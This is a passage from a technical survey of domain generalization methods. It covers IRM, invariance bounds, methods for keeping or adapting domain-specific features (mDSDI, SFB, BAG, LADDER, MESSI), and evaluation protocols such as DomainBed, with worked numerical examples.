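The unequal class shares may also explain the failure. Guo and colleagues describe the relation between shape and label as the same in every domain, but these numbers make that impossible. If shape indicates the right label 75% of the time, label 1 can make up at most 75% of a domain, even if every digit in it has the matching shape. In a domain where label 1 makes up 90%, shape must have a different relation to the label, which could lead IRM to reject it. A second experiment is more convincing because Guo and colleagues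 balanced the classes within each domain and IRM still failed. With balanced classes, the domain alone does not predict the label, but a network can combine it with colour and apply a separate colour rule in each domain.

To fix this, they add class-wise distribution matching to the IRM penalty. Matching makes the representations of different domains overlap, so the IRM condition can be applied to values the domains share. They report a large improvement on their dataset. Like class-wise matching alone, the combination is weak when the mix of inputs within a class changes.

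### Invariance and diversity in one bound

No penalty computed on the training domains can detect a feature that stays the same in all of them and changes only later. Wang and colleagues build this into a bound on the error in a new domain. They divide the features into three groups:

- *domain-invariant* features have the same distribution in every domain, including new ones
- *spurious invariant* features have the same distribution in all the training domains but a different one in some new domain
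- *domain-variant* features already differ between training domains.

Fur colour is a spurious invariant feature if cats are black and dogs are white in every training domain, but the colours are swapped in a new domain.

Apart from constant factors, the bound on the error in a new domain is the sum of five terms:

1. the weighted average error in the training domains
2. the distance between the new domain and the range that the training domains cover, measured on domain-variant features
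3. the largest distance between two training domains, also on domain-variant features
4. the response of the classifier to spurious invariant features
5. any difference between domains in the rule that connects features to labels.

Perfect matching removes the second and third terms. It cannot affect the fourth, because matching has nothing to correct when the training domains already agree. *Domain augmentation*, which creates artificial training domains, can reduce the fourth term by making a hidden feature vary. For example, if some training pictures show white cats, fur colour becomes a domain-variant feature and matching can act on it. Augmentation that changes only features that already vary leaves the fourth term unchanged and may increase the third. In this bound, invariance and diversity apply to different features, which explains why a developer might want both, whereas in earlier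 bounds they were competing goals for the same features.

The bound rests on the strong assumption that the domain-invariant features alone determine the label in each domain. If the labelling rule is also the same in every domain, all domains must have the same class shares, which excludes both the 50% and 90% example and the pneumonia data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption leaves out domain-specific features that help with prediction. Their analysis also covers only two classes.

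Wang and colleagues tested MixStyle, which creates new styles by blending the feature statistics of pictures from different domains, together with a matching penalty based on optimal transport. For most of the 12 held-out domains, using both gave a smaller gap between test and training error than using either alone. A smaller gap does not by itself show better accuracy, because it can come from a higher training error. On photographs in PACS, the matching penalty widened the gap and raised the training error, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it destroyed information about the classes.

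### A test of IRM on text

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) provide some of the most favourable evidence for IRM. They used a frozen language model, DistilBERT, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only the last layer. The tasks were to judge whether book reviews were helpful, sort news articles by topic, and tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. In each task they created a shortcut in three ways: by letting the label determine it, by giving it a hidden cause shared with the label, or by selecting which texts to include.

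When the label determined the shortcut, the researchers inserted a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout each review. The word matched the label 70% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and never in the test data. Ordinary training reached 11.7% accuracy on the test reviews, and IRM reached 67.2%. Across the nine combinations of task and shortcut, IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points at test and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on data like the training data. The gains tended to grow with the difference between the two training domains. If the domains do not differ, IRM reduces to ordinary training.

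Grunenwald and colleagues set λ to 100 after comparing four values by accuracy in the shifted test domain, a comparison that a developer would not be able to make. Its results contradict their statement that IRM consistently did better than ordinary training. For shortcuts with a hidden common cause, ordinary training was more accurate than IRM at all four values in all 12 combinations of task and label noise. On news articles with 20% label noise, for example, it scored 81.4%, and IRM at λ = 100 scored 77.0%. These figures are averages over several strengths of the shortcut, which may explain why they differ from the main results.

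Grunenwald and colleagues tested a more natural shortcut, the link between gender and profession in online biographies. They selected training biographies so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession 99% of the time in one domain and 80% in the other, then reversed the link in the test data. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ordinary training to 78.8% with IRM. The hardest pair was attorney and paralegal, where IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly worse than guessing.

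In film reviews, the shortcut was an actor's name, with Morgan Freeman inserted into positive reviews and Adam Sandler into negative ones. The table shows accuracy on unmodified reviews, accuracy on reviews with the misleading name, and the average over all test conditions.

| Training | Unmodified | Misleading name | All test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 57.4% | 73.9% |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 71.6% | 67.1% | 70.4% |

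A weight of 10 gave the best overall accuracy, 74.5%, but left the classifier much more sensitive to the name. The names probably carried some information about sentiment from DistilBERT's own training, so suppressing them lowered accuracy, unlike suppressing "moon" and "sun".

Two domains were enough here although the representation has 768 features, probably because the researchers varied one shortcut and kept everything else similar, so few features changed between domains. Freezing the language model also limited what training could do to satisfy the penalty. A network that can adjust all its layers could learn to encode the domain, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment. Grunenwald and colleagues leave fully trained language models to future work.

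## Separating domain-specific features and deciding whether to keep them

The penalties above push a network to drop any feature that differs between domains, even if it is useful, as the actors' names in the film reviews probably were. A network can instead store its domain-specific features in a separate part, which the developer can use, adjust for the new domain or switch off.

### Two encoders

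*Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization* (Bui, Tran and colleagues, 2021) starts with pictures of dogs and fish. Photographs often show a house or the sea behind the animal, while sketches show only the animal. A representation with the same distribution in both domains has to leave out the background, even though the background could help identify the animal in an unclear photograph.

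Their method, mDSDI, has two encoders. Q(x) holds the invariant features, R(x) holds the domain-specific ones, and the last layer receives both vectors joined end to end. Training combines four losses:

- *Invariance.* A domain classifier learns to name the domain from Q(x), and Q changes to make it fail, as in DANN.
- *Specificity.* A second domain classifier learns to name the domain from R(x), and R changes to help it succeed.
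- *Separation.* The loss grows with the covariances between the features in Q(x) and those in R(x).
- *Classification.* This is the ordinary loss on the label, computed from both vectors.

The separation loss removes only linear relations. If a feature in Q takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and a feature in R is its square, their covariance is zero even though the first determines the second. Bui and colleagues list nonlinear dependence among the problems they have not solved.

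The method also rehearses the move to a new domain, a technique known as meta-learning. In each round it sets one training domain aside and adjusts only R and the last layer (call their weights w):

1. Take a trial step from w to w′ that lowers the classification loss on the other training domains.
2. Measure the loss of w′ on the domain set aside.
3. Change the original w so that the trial step would end with a lower loss there.

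This favours domain-specific features that transfer from one training domain to another. Q stays fixed during the rehearsal because its features should not need adapting.

Bui and colleagues tested the parts of the method on PACS and on Background-Coloured-MNIST, a digit dataset they created in which each digit class has its own background colour within a domain.

| Version | Background-Coloured-MNIST | PACS |
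|---|---|---|
| Invariant features only | 65.7% | 83.7% |
| Domain-specific features only | 70.7% | 83.4% |
| Both, no separation loss | 81.4% | 83.9% |
| Both, no meta-learning | 80.4% | 84.4% |
| Both, meta-learning on Q and R | 82.1% | 85.2% |
| Full method | 89.7% | 86.2% |

The digit dataset suits the method because each class in the test domain has a background similar to one it had in some training domain, so the background is sure to remain useful. The gain on PACS is much smaller, and ordinary training already reaches 85.5% there. Across seven standard collections, mDSDI averaged 67.9%, compared with 66.6% for ordinary training and 67.5% for CORAL. On Office-Home, it beat CORAL on artworks and photographs, whose backgrounds are informative, but did slightly worse on clip art and product pictures, which mostly have plain backgrounds. This pattern is consistent with backgrounds producing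 the gain.

The rehearsal does not help if the link between feature and label reverses. In the reversed domain of Coloured MNIST, mDSDI scored 10.1%, and the 14 other methods in the comparison also scored about 10%. Colour agrees with the label in both training domains, so setting one of them aside does not reveal that colour is unreliable.

In an appendix, Bui and colleagues warn that domain-specific features can hurt in a new domain. When the yellow background that the digit 2 had in training appears behind the digit 1 at test, accuracy on the digit 1 drops by 40%. They consider such swaps unlikely in practice, because camels, for example, will mostly still appear in deserts, but they have no theorem that predicts when the features will hurt.

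### Suppressing channels instead

Pei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*, add a gate to a single network instead of using a second encoder. For each picture, the gate computes a number between 0 and 1 for every channel (one entry of the representation) and multiplies the channel by it. One loss penalises every open channel. Two others reward gated features that are informative about the label and penalise those informative about the domain.

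To measure that information, the method compares two tables for each batch of pictures. One records how similar each pair's features are, and the other records which pairs come from the same domain. For example, if a batch has two pictures from each of two domains, the measure is 1 bit when the features are identical within each domain and have zero similarity across domains, and 0 when all four pictures have the same features.

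Another loss protects useful channels by penalizing changes in the representation when the method swaps style statistics, such as each channel's average and spread, between pictures.

Pei and colleagues then applied four existing methods, including IRM and V-REx, to the resulting features. On Camelyon17, accuracy was between 84.3% and 86.6%, compared with 71.6% to 76.1% on features from ordinary training. On iWildCam, scores rose from about 29% to between 31% and 33%. These comparisons test all parts of their approach together, so they do not show how much the gate contributed.

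The gate acts on whole channels, so if one channel mixes the stain of a tissue sample with the shape of its cells, the gate can only turn both down together. The approach also leaves the developer with no domain-specific features to adapt later, whereas mDSDI keeps them.

### The case for dropping and the case for keeping

A feature that differs between training domains can change again in a new one, and its relationship to the label there is unknown without data from that domain. In Coloured MNIST, a classifier that follows colour could have any accuracy from 0% to 100% in a new domain, depending on how often colour agrees with the label. A classifier that follows shape is right 75% of the time. Following colour instead of shape can therefore raise accuracy by at most 25 points but lower it by up to 75. Tests on the training domains don't reveal this risk because the feature raises accuracy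 there, as hospital-specific features did in the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues.

Domain-specific features may be worth keeping when the stable features are too weak to classify well alone. If shape were right only 55% of the time, following colour instead could raise accuracy by up to 45 points or lower it by up to 55, and a developer who expected the usual link between colour and label to persist would have good reason to use colour. Bui and colleagues found pictures in VLCS that are labelled "bird" but show only sky, and a classifier that ignores backgrounds can only guess on them. Many links between domain-specific features and labels also have lasting causes, as the link between camels and deserts does.

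There are also theorems in favor of keeping the domain-specific features. Bui and colleagues prove that if these features carry ε bits of extra information about the label in a training domain, a representation restricted to invariant features loses those ε bits. In *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) prove that the best predictor using both kinds of feature has a lower expected loss than the best one using invariant features alone, if the domain-specific features still carry information about the label once the invariant ones are known.

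Both results assume the correct link between features and label for the domain in question. In the reversed domain of Coloured MNIST, colour is highly informative, but a classifier that uses the colour-label link from training is wrong 90% of the time. The theorems show what a developer could gain by knowing the new link, which is a reason to look for ways to learn it.

### Causal features against all features

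The same dispute exists for tabular data, where the features are named columns and the developer chooses which to include. In theory, the developer should include only the causes of the outcome, because a causal mechanism should work the same way everywhere. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* On their prediction tasks, models that used all the features consistently did better in new domains than models restricted to causal ones.

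Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three tasks with the largest gaps, which concern income, public health coverage and voting. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, while for many of the non-causal features this relation barely changed. The models with all features therefore had more stable information.

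Machlanski and colleagues suspect that some features were wrongly classified as causal or that unrecorded factors affected the outcome. A true cause's relation to the outcome can be unstable if other causes are missing from the data and vary between domains. An effect of the outcome can also be a stable predictor, as when a doctor infers an illness from its symptoms.

They add a simulation in which the outcome is

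y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is a cause, r is a set of non-causal features and s is the strength of their link to y. Training uses s = 1. A regression on all the features does better than one on x alone if s is still 1 at test, and worse if s has become −1.

Suppose x and r are uncorrelated, the training set is large, and b·r and the noise each have a variance of 1. By the formula, the average squared error is then 1 + (1 − s)² with all the features and 1 + s² with x alone, so using all the features gives a lower error when s is above 1/2.

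| Strength of the link at test | All features | Cause only |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| s = 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| s = 0 | 2 | 1 |
| s = −1 | 5 | 2 |

A model that uses all features does better than the causal model as long as the link keeps more than half its strength. So a moderate change between domains is not enough to make the causal model better, which is consistent with the results of Nastl and Hardt.

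The reply explains their finding but does not overturn it, because it does not rerun the real tasks with better-chosen causes. A developer with several training domains can better decide which features to keep by measuring how much each feature's relation to the label varies across those domains than by relying on a list of presumed causes.

### Features that only some domains share

A feature that varies across the full set of domains may be stable within a subset. In PACS, photographs and paintings often show dogs in yards, while cartoons and sketches have white backgrounds. The yard is then a useful feature in two domains and absent from the other two.

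*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* turns this into an argument against demanding invariance everywhere. It considers a representation Z that maximises

(information about the label) − λ × (sum over pairs of domains of the information that Z gives about which of the two a picture came from, once the label is known).

Each added domain brings new pairs, and no pair's term can be negative, so the best achievable value can only fall or stay the same. The number of pairs grows from 3 with three domains to 45 with ten. The paper proves that if the best representation satisfies every constraint exactly, its information about the label cannot increase as domains are added.

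The theorem applies to useful and spurious information alike. In Coloured MNIST, for example, colour also carries information about the label, and the constraint is meant to remove it. Experiments are needed to determine whether losing information matters in a new domain.

The paper tested this on digits that vary in both rotation and colour, splitting a fixed number of training pictures among more and more domains. With a light CORAL penalty, accuracy peaked at 72.0% and fell to 69.4% with the most domains. With a penalty 500 times as heavy, it peaked at 67.7% and fell to 59.8%. Having fewer pictures per domain could explain some decline, but not why a heavier penalty makes the decline steeper.

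The proposed remedy, MESSI, replaces the single representation with six small networks called experts. A router gives each expert a weight for each picture, and the final representation is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. Each expert has its own matching penalty, which counts most for the classes and pairs of domains that the router sends to that expert. One expert could then align dogs in photographs with dogs in paintings, with a weaker penalty for failing to match sketches. Other losses concentrate the weights for each picture on few experts, ensure that all the experts are used across pictures, and keep their outputs different.

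On the digits, MESSI peaked at 75.3% and ended at 73.5%. An experiment on PACS gives a better idea of why it works, because every version has the same six experts:

| Matching penalty | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| None | 89.1% |
| All domains, equally | 87.1% |
| Random selection of pairs | 87.0% |
| Pairs chosen by the router, without the losses on routing | 89.0% |
| Full MESSI | 90.9% |

Matching every domain gave worse results than no matching, and choosing the pairs through the router only brought the results back to that baseline. They improved on it when the routing losses were added. In a new domain, the method also depends on the router sending unfamiliar pictures to a suitable expert, which the theory does not guarantee.

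### Relearning the link without labels

Unlabelled pictures from the new domain can reveal how a domain-specific feature relates to the label there. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, developed a method for this called stable feature boosting (SFB). During training, it splits the representation into a stable part s and an unstable part u, using the IRM penalty for the stable part and another penalty to make the two parts independent among pictures with the same label. In the new domain it then takes five steps:

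1. Predict each picture's label from s. These provisional labels, or pseudo-labels, contain errors.
2. Estimate how accurate the pseudo-labels are for each class, using the predictor's own probabilities.
3. Train a new classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from u alone.
4. Correct the new classifier's probabilities for the errors in the pseudo-labels.
5. Combine the result with the prediction from s.

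Step 3 has to leave out s because a classifier with access to s could reproduce the pseudo-labels perfectly and would learn nothing about u.

For two classes, let ŷ be the pseudo-label, and let a₀ and a₁ be its accuracy on pictures whose true label is 0 and 1. The correction in step 4 is

P(y = 1 ∣ u) = [P(ŷ = 1 ∣ u) + a₀ − 1] / (a₀ + a₁ − 1).

In the test domain of Coloured MNIST, colour agrees with the true label 10% of the time, but the developer does not know this. The pseudo-labels come from shape and are right 75% of the time. Colour agrees with a pseudo-label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 30% of pictures. The developer can count this without any true labels. The correction then gives

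(0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.5 = 10%.

Colour therefore predicts the wrong label 90% of the time. Reversing its predictions gives 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for shape, and the corrected classifier is more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

The actual algorithm uses probabilities as pseudo-labels, which is equivalent to drawing each label at random with the predicted probability. Labels drawn this way are right only 62.5% of the time, and colour agrees with them in 40% of pictures, but the correction again gives 10%.

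Step 5 adds the log-odds from s and u and subtracts the log-odds of the label's overall frequency, so that the frequency does not count twice. When the labels are equally common, this is the same as multiplying the odds. Reversed colour has odds of 9 to 1 and shape has odds of 3 to 1, so the combined odds are 27 to 1 when the two features agree and 3 to 1 in favour of reversed colour when they conflict.

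In the experiment, adaptation raised SFB's accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a network trained on labelled pictures from the test domain. On PACS, adaptation added two to three points in each of the four domains. On Camelyon17, Eastwood and colleagues found that all the methods they compared did about equally well after careful tuning.

A weak stable predictor makes the method less precise, because the correction divides by a₀ + a₁ − 1. This division doubles any sampling error in the measured agreement when the predictor is 75% accurate, and multiplies it by ten when the predictor is 55% accurate.

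### The independence assumption

The correction assumes that s and u are independent among pictures of the new domain with the same label. In Coloured MNIST, this means that colour is equally likely to be misleading whether or not shape is. Multiplying the two rates in the calculation of the 30% relied on the same assumption.

Eastwood and colleagues use two fair coins, s and u, to show why the assumption cannot simply be dropped. Each coin is 0 or 1. In one world the label is 1 only if s = 1 and u = 1. In another it is 1 only if s = 1 and u = 0. Both worlds have the same unlabelled data and the same relation between s and the label, but when s = 1, the same value of u gives opposite labels in the two worlds, so no method can tell them apart without labels.

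SFB would fail on a slightly changed version of Coloured MNIST. Suppose that colour in the test domain depends on the digit's shape instead of its final label, and agrees with the label that shape indicates 30% of the time. The unlabelled pictures have the same mix of shapes and colours as before, so SFB again estimates that colour agrees with the label 10% of the time. The true figure is now 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 40%. The combined predictor still follows reversed colour whenever it conflicts with shape, but reversed colour is now right only 60% of the time, so adaptation lowers accuracy from 75% to 60%.

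Some violations do less damage. In a simulation where s directly influenced u, SFB still reached 88.6%, up from 74.9% before adaptation. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the dependence was weak in that test domain, or that a milder condition would be enough.

### When the frequency of the labels changes too

SFB also needs the stable predictor's probabilities to remain accurate in the new domain, which they don't when the disease rate changes. The white patch in the lung, for instance, meant pneumonia 81% of the time at Mount Sinai and 9% at NIH, so pseudo-labels based on the Mount Sinai figure would be badly wrong at NIH.

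Li and colleagues address this with a method called BAG. It uses the factor by which the stable features multiply the odds of the label, which is eight for the patch at both hospitals. BAG obtains this factor by removing a learned label frequency from the stable predictor. The domain-specific features then supply both their own evidence and the odds specific to the new domain. Like SFB, BAG corrects them with pseudo-labels, but it takes the pseudo-labels' accuracy in each class from the training domains. Those accuracies remain valid when only the label frequencies change.

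BAG also trains one classifier per training domain on the domain-specific features and weights each classifier by how likely the picture is to come from that domain. It can use these classifiers when the stable features are too weak to produce good pseudo-labels.

With the same small network on PACS, BAG averaged 83.4%, SFB 81.2% and ordinary training 78.0%. On DomainNet, a large collection in six styles, BAG averaged 44.8%, SFB 43.5% and ordinary training 40.9%. Part of the advantage over ordinary training may come from the unlabelled test pictures, which ordinary training does not use.

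The proof that BAG can separate invariant from domain-specific features requires at least one more domain than there are domain-specific features. Training on PACS uses three domains, which is enough for two domain-specific features. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are hard to verify and recommend testing whether the two parts are independent.

### Using style only to choose a classifier

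In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use domain-specific features only to find similar training domains. Their method, LADDER, trains one encoder for content and one for style, freezes both and fits a separate classifier on the content features of each training domain. It also stores the distribution of style features in each domain. Given a set of unlabelled pictures from a new domain, LADDER measures the distance d from their style distribution to each stored one. It then selects the nearest domains and weights their classifiers in proportion to exp(−d/τ), where τ is a setting. With distances of 1, 2 and 3 and τ = 1, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%.

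This works only if domains that look alike also map content to labels in similar ways, and if some training domains are close to the new one. The coverage term in the paper's error bound is (K/E)^(1/m), where K is the number of domains selected, E is the number available and m is the number of dimensions along which styles vary. With K fixed, halving this term takes four times as many available domains if m is 2, and 32 times as many if m is 5.

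How much the weights help depends on the data. On FMoW satellite images, ordinary training reached 46.7%, equal weights 49.7%, and LADDER 50.2%. On iWildCam, where Jiang and colleagues computed separate weights for each camera location, equal weights reached 44.4% and LADDER 61.7%. On a measure that counts rare and common species equally, the weights raised the score from 4.5% to 11.6%, though a competing method that also used the locations reached 14.7%.

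In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) use the unlabelled inputs from each new domain to decide which features of tabular data to include. This can work because a shift often changes the distribution of the inputs. In Coloured MNIST, for example, shape and colour indicate the same label in 67.5% of training pictures and 30% of test pictures, a change that is detectable without labels. In simulations and two applications, choosing the features for each domain gave better predictions than any fixed choice they tried, including causal features alone.

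### When to keep, adapt or drop

Keeping domain-specific features with fixed weights makes sense when the stable features leave many cases undecided and there is some reason beyond the training data to expect the link between the domain-specific features and the label to last. Camels, for example, will probably go on living in deserts, but a hospital's share of pneumonia patients depends on whom doctors send there and can change within a year.

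Adapting to a new domain requires a batch of unlabelled pictures from it. SFB suits cases where the stable predictor is clearly better than chance, its probabilities are still accurate, and the stable and domain-specific features are plausibly independent for a given label. If the label frequencies may have changed, a correction like BAG's is safer. LADDER needs many training domains, some of them similar to the new one.

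A developer can test the adaptation by treating one training domain as new, hiding its labels, and then checking whether the adapted predictor did better than the stable one. This test cannot rule out a dependence that first appears in the actual new domain, but a few labels from that domain can. For example, colour and label agreed in 10% of pictures in one version of the Coloured MNIST test domain and 40% in the other, so 50 labelled pictures would include about 5 matches in the first version and about 20 in the second.

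If images arrive one at a time from unknown sources, there is no batch to adapt to, and dropping the domain-specific features limits the possible loss. Dropping is also right when the developer objects to the feature itself, such as the traces of a portable scanner, because adaptation would keep those traces if they predicted pneumonia in the new hospital.

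## Testing on unseen domains

Accuracy on new pictures from the training domains can be a misleading estimate of accuracy on a new domain, as it was in the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues. A developer who has no data from the new domain can instead train on all but one of the available domains and test on the remaining one as a substitute.

### Holding out whole domains

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) turned this idea into DomainBed, a software testbed that many researchers still use. For each training method, the procedure is:

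1. Choose one domain as the test domain, and split the pictures of every domain at random into parts of 80% and 20%.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of a penalty, and train one network with each on the larger parts of the other domains.
3. Choose one of the 20 networks using the smaller parts of the training domains.
4. Measure its accuracy in the test domain.
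5. Repeat with each domain as the test domain, then repeat everything three times with new settings, starting weights and splits.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, repeating the random search for training settings as well as the training itself. Many studies repeat only the training, with different random seeds. Repeating the search as well shows whether a method scored best because its search happened to find good settings.

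The mean over test domains can hide large differences. On VLCS, ordinary training averaged 77.4%, but its accuracy in the four domains ranged from 63.3% to 97.6%. Comparing methods on their worst domain can also change which one looks better. In *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026) list a mean of 77.5% on VLCS for ordinary training and 77.2% for MLDG, which simulates changes of domain during training. In the worst domain, MLDG has the higher accuracy, 65.2% compared with 64.3%.

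Coloured MNIST is an extreme case. DomainBed holds out each of its three domains in turn, and ordinary training averages 52.0%, about the same as guessing between two labels, although no single domain has an accuracy near 50%. Colour usually matches the label in two of the domains, and the relationship is reversed in the third. When one of the first two is the test domain, the training data include the reversed domain, so colour barely predicts the label across the training data as a whole. The best predictor then follows shape and is right 75% of the time. When the reversed domain is the test domain, the network follows colour and is right 10% of the time. The mean of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%, close to the measured average.

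### Choosing settings without the test domain

Step 3 can use the training domains in two ways. *Training-domain validation* picks the network with the highest accuracy on pictures held out from those domains, which makes sense if the new domain resembles them. *Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* leaves out each training domain in turn and trains extra networks on the rest. It picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the left-out domains, then retrains with those settings on all the training domains. This method needs more computation, and each extra network has one fewer domain to learn from.

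Some papers have instead chosen settings by accuracy in the test domain, or have not explained their choice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran all three versions to measure the difference.

| How the settings were chosen | Coloured MNIST, ordinary training | Coloured MNIST, IRM | Seven datasets, ordinary training | Seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
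| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM beats ordinary training on Coloured MNIST by almost 12 points with test-domain selection, but has no advantage with training-domain validation. Switching to test-domain selection also raises IRM's average over seven datasets from 66.0% to 69.2%, which puts it ahead of ordinary training, and most of that rise comes from Coloured MNIST. If IRM were tuned on the test domain and ordinary training on the training domains, IRM's lead on Coloured MNIST would appear to be 18 points.

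Choosing a network by its test-domain accuracy inflates results even when no setting is better than another. Suppose 20 networks look equally good on the training domains, and their accuracies in the test domain vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 is on average 3.7 points above their mean. Choosing with one set of test-domain pictures and evaluating with another does not solve this, because the chosen network really is better in that domain, and a developer without labels from the domain could not have known to choose it.

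The number of candidates matters too. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed only 20 evaluations on the test domain and always used the final version of each network. If they had considered 51 saved versions (checkpoints) of each network, they would have had 1,020 candidates.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* that no rule based only on the training domains can always find the best checkpoint. Suppose two checkpoints give different answers for some picture. One possible new domain consists of copies of that picture labelled with the first checkpoint's answer, and another of copies labelled with the second's. The training data are the same in both cases, so any rule must make the same choice in both, and it will be wrong in one of them. The proof allows for any new domain, so a rule could still work well on the kinds of shift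 that occur in practice.

Their experiments show how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. They saved 51 checkpoints in each of 540 training runs, and in 391 runs several checkpoints came within half a point of the best accuracy on the training domains. Among these near-ties, they chose the checkpoint whose probabilities best fitted held-out pictures from the training domains. On the 360 runs not used to develop the rule, this improved the probabilities in the test domain and changed mean accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Individual runs changed more, with test-domain accuracy falling by at least one point in 76 of the 540 runs and by three points or more in about one run in 20.

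The rule needs the accuracy condition. When Liu and colleagues selected networks by calibration error alone on Office-Home, they picked the one from before training in about 95% of runs, and its test accuracy was around 2%. A network that spreads its probability evenly over many classes is well calibrated because its low confidence matches its low accuracy.

Another option is to reserve a domain for choosing settings. WILDS, a collection of datasets from real applications, does this for Camelyon17, with three hospitals for training, one for validation and one for testing. But *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, by Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, found almost no correlation between accuracy at the validation hospital and at the test hospital. A single validation hospital may differ from the training hospitals in other ways than a new hospital does.

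### DomainBed and what followed

Before DomainBed, studies differed in the networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings they used to compare methods. In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight other methods under the same conditions. With training-domain validation, CORAL had the highest average accuracy over the seven datasets, 67.2%, only 0.2 points above ordinary training. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on four of the datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed this mainly to a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning, and noted that the same changes might improve other methods.

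Two tables from 2026 show how much the comparison has changed since then. Yeom and colleagues published the first, and their figures for the older methods appear to come from a later version of the DomainBed paper. Chen and Seghouane published the second in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, for which they retrained every method under one protocol. TerraIncognita contains photographs from wildlife cameras at four locations.

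| Source of the figures | PACS, ordinary training | PACS, IRM | PACS, CORAL | TerraIncognita, ordinary training | TerraIncognita, CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed, 2020 | 85.7% | 84.4% | 86.0% | 47.2% | 46.4% |
| Comparison table, 2026 | 85.5% | 83.5% | 86.2% | 46.1% | 47.6% |
| New training runs, 2026 | 84.1% | – | 82.9% | 49.0% | 41.6% |

On PACS, the three methods are within three points of one another in every row. In the 2020 results, CORAL leads ordinary training by 0.3 points, which is less than the standard error of 0.5 on the ordinary training result, so these results don't show which of the two is better.

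On TerraIncognita, CORAL is 1.5 points ahead in the comparison table and 7.4 points behind in the new runs. Chen and Seghouane report a spread of about one point for each of their figures, so random seeds are unlikely to explain the reversal. The training set-up is a more likely cause, because they used the same batch size, dropout rate and number of steps for all methods with a given network, whereas DomainBed searches for suitable settings for each method. The order depends on the selection rule even within DomainBed's 2020 results, where CORAL leads by 48.1% to 46.2% under leave-one-domain-out selection.

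The main conclusion from 2020 has held up better than these rankings. Chen and Seghouane compared 12 existing methods with ordinary training on four datasets. Only two had a higher average than ordinary training, by at most 0.7 points, and their own method gained 0.8 points. Replacing ResNet-50 with a larger, more recent network raised their method's average from 69.5% to 76.6%.

Yeom and colleagues report a larger advantage for a new method, which scored 73.0% against 68.9% for ordinary training on the same four datasets. The lower figure seems to come from an older paper, so part of the difference could reflect changes in the set-up, as with CORAL.

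### Video, sound and other inputs

Most of this evidence comes from single pictures. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to networks that take several kinds of input. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets, which cover recognizing actions from video, sound and motion; diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound; and detecting sentiment from video, sound and text. For each method, they tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, and chose among them by training-domain validation.

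Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only "marginal" improvements over ordinary training, but their results look more favourable to these methods. With video and sound from kitchens, the best method reached 64.9%, compared with 59.8% for ordinary training. On the motors, the best reached 78.2%, compared with 69.9%. On sentiment, the best method led by only one point. Three of the eight specialised methods had a higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten comparisons with several training domains.

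The rankings changed from task to task. MBCD, which was best on the kitchen videos, came last on the motors, below ordinary training. Every method did much worse than a network trained on data from the test domain. In one operating condition of the motors, the best method reached 51.1%, while a network trained on that condition reached 99.8%.

A new domain may also have worse sensors. When Dong and colleagues blurred the video in a dataset of actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters, accuracy fell by 8 to 13 points, and the method that had ranked second on clean data dropped to seventh. Removing the video lowered accuracy by at least 36 points, and removing the sound lowered it by at most about three. A developer who expects such faults should include them in the test.

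### Finding the source of the error

A low score in the test domain can have several causes that call for different remedies. Galstyan and colleagues separate them by measuring four error rates:

- A, the network's error in the training domains
- B, the lowest error in the test domain that any last layer could reach with the representation frozen
- C, the error in the test domain of a single last layer fitted to the training and test domains together
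- D, the network's actual error in the test domain.

The actual error is then the sum of four parts:

D = A + (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C).

If A is large, the network has not learned even the training data, for instance because a penalty was too heavy. If B − A is large, the features do not separate the classes in the new domain. If C − B is large, the features separate the classes there, but in a different way from the training domains, so no single last layer suits both the new domain and the training domains. If D − C is large, a suitable last layer exists, but training failed to find it.

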